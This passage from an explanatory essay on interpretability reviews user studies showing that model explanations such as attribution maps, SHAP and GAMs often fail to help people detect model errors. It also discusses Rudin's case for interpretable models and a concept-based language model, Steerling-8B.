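The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see this number corrected the price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole country. Too much information seems to have been the cause, because the difference nearly disappeared when participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual. People who could see the model also corrected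 it better when they had made their own estimates first. People who can predict a model may therefore still fail to notice when it is wrong.

### Looking for faults

Developers have a different task, which is to find out whether a model is fit for use. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) built faults into image classifiers and checked which ones attribution maps reveal. One test placed all the birds in front of a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier learned to recognize the backgrounds, and the maps highlighted them. Another test gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. The map for a mislabeled picture looked much the same as the map from a classifier trained with the right label, so it didn't reveal the error.

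They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, the breeds the classifier predicted, and maps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, then rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Classifier | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
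|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These median ratings suggest that people could find faults, mostly by noticing when a classifier named the wrong breed rather than by using the maps. With the classifier that relied on backgrounds, most people noticed that the map did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may depend more on maps in subjects less familiar to them than dogs.

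The researchers had also planted the background fault themselves and knew to look for it. According to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), explanations often confirm suspected shortcuts but seem poor at detecting unexpected ones.

Professional data scientists also had trouble. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a model that predicted income and a tool for explaining it. The tool was either SHAP or a generalized additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to display as a set of curves. The researchers had planted common problems in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, to imitate filling in missing values with the average. This made the predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed. One saw the jump and, without knowing the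 reason for it, concluded that it "makes sense".

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct charts, but they rated it just as ready for use. Few people in any group could say what the charts measured, and only 5.6% accurately described the score on the axis for explanations of single predictions. People with more experience in machine learning read the charts better and were more reluctant to approve the model. Kaur (2024) reports that several studies of practitioners and lay users have since found the same misuse and excessive trust.

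Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, compared more kinds of explanation. Their "attention" explanations were heatmaps for an image classifier, not the attention weights of a language model. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), SmoothGrad and a forerunner of Grad-CAM. They divided 180 psychology students into nine groups, one of which got no explanations, and asked them to predict which bird pictures the classifier would get right.

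Students who saw heatmaps did no better than those who saw no explanations. Students did significantly better with concept scores from TCAV, or with examples of how a picture would have to change to get a different answer. They rated these two kinds of explanation 7.4 and 7.2 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 9, and rated no heatmap method above 2.1. Akula and Zhu do not give the prediction scores, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

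### What separates successes from failures

The kind of data seems to matter, since LIME helped with census records but not with film reviews. A weight for education applies to every record, but a weight for "bittersweet" is useful only for the few reviews that contain the word. Concept scores have a similar advantage over heatmaps, because they describe a whole category of pictures. But tabular data doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help, since the data scientists who misread SHAP were also working with census records.

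Expertise helps people read an explanation correctly, but being able to act on it may matter even more. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM on their classifier of doctors and nurses, they already knew it performed poorly, and they could change the training data and measure the result. The testers and online workers in the studies above could only accept or reject what they saw.

A map can also reveal only faults that involve part of the picture, such as reliance on the background or a source tag, so it cannot show that a training label was wrong. Tracing predictions to training examples is better suited to finding wrong labels, and Adebayo and colleagues found it promising in a first trial.

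The largest organized attempt to make explanations useful was the explainable AI program run from 2017 to 2021 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It aimed to help users understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. The program's retrospective concluded that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough. It also warned that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse, which fits the apartment experiments. It concluded that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, but Bansal and colleagues found this only for book reviews, and the opposite for their other two tasks. The retrospective found no single kind of explanation that suited every user and task.

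### Building models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation added afterwards is an approximation and must be wrong in some cases, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. People who cannot tell when the explanation is wrong should not trust it or the model with decisions about bail or medical treatment. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read its actual computation.

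A GAM is one such model. It adds up separate functions of each input:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + ...

Each function in a generalized additive model (GAM) can be drawn as a curve, however irregular its shape. Doctors looking at a GAM for pneumonia patients could see directly that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

Rudin argued that interpretable models often perform as well as complex ones on data with meaningful features, contrary to the usual objection, and some results from the user studies support her. On the census data Kaur and colleagues used, the GAM was right 90.7% of the time, and the more complex model that SHAP explained was right 90.4%. Data scientists also read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's. Hase and Bansal's Prototype model came within 0.3 points of an ordinary neural network on film reviews and within 1.6 points on census records.

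However, these tasks were small. A GAM needs inputs that each mean something on their own, unlike the brightness of a single pixel. Until recently, there was also little evidence that anyone could build a large language model this way without losing much of its ability.

The company Guide Labs addressed this in 2026 with Steerling-8B, the model trained to restore hidden words. Just before the output, Madsen and colleagues inserted a layer that represents the text as a sum of concepts. A program labeled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000. Another part of the representation holds whatever the concepts do not cover. The score of each possible word then splits exactly:

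score(word) = Σ contributions of known concepts + contribution of the rest

If "butter" gets 2 points from the concept "cooking", 1 from "France" and 0.5 from everything else, its score is 3.5. Removing "cooking" at this point lowers the score to 1.5. Users can therefore change the output by strengthening or weakening a concept, without retraining the model.

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept layer hurts performance by training models with and without it, across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. The layer made the models slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. Larger models were also easier to interpret by the company's own measures, such as how much of each prediction came from known concepts. This comparison is better evidence against the performance objection than Steerling-8B's benchmark scores, since the models it competes with differ from it in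 many other ways. The evidence does not extend to the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable than Steerling-8B.

The exact sum also covers only the last step, from concepts to words. An ordinary transformer still determines which concepts are present, and it is no easier to read than before. An exact explanation also doesn't guarantee that people will notice a model's mistakes. In the apartment experiments, people overlooked a bad price even when the model had only two visible numbers to multiply, and Steerling-8B uses thousands of concepts.
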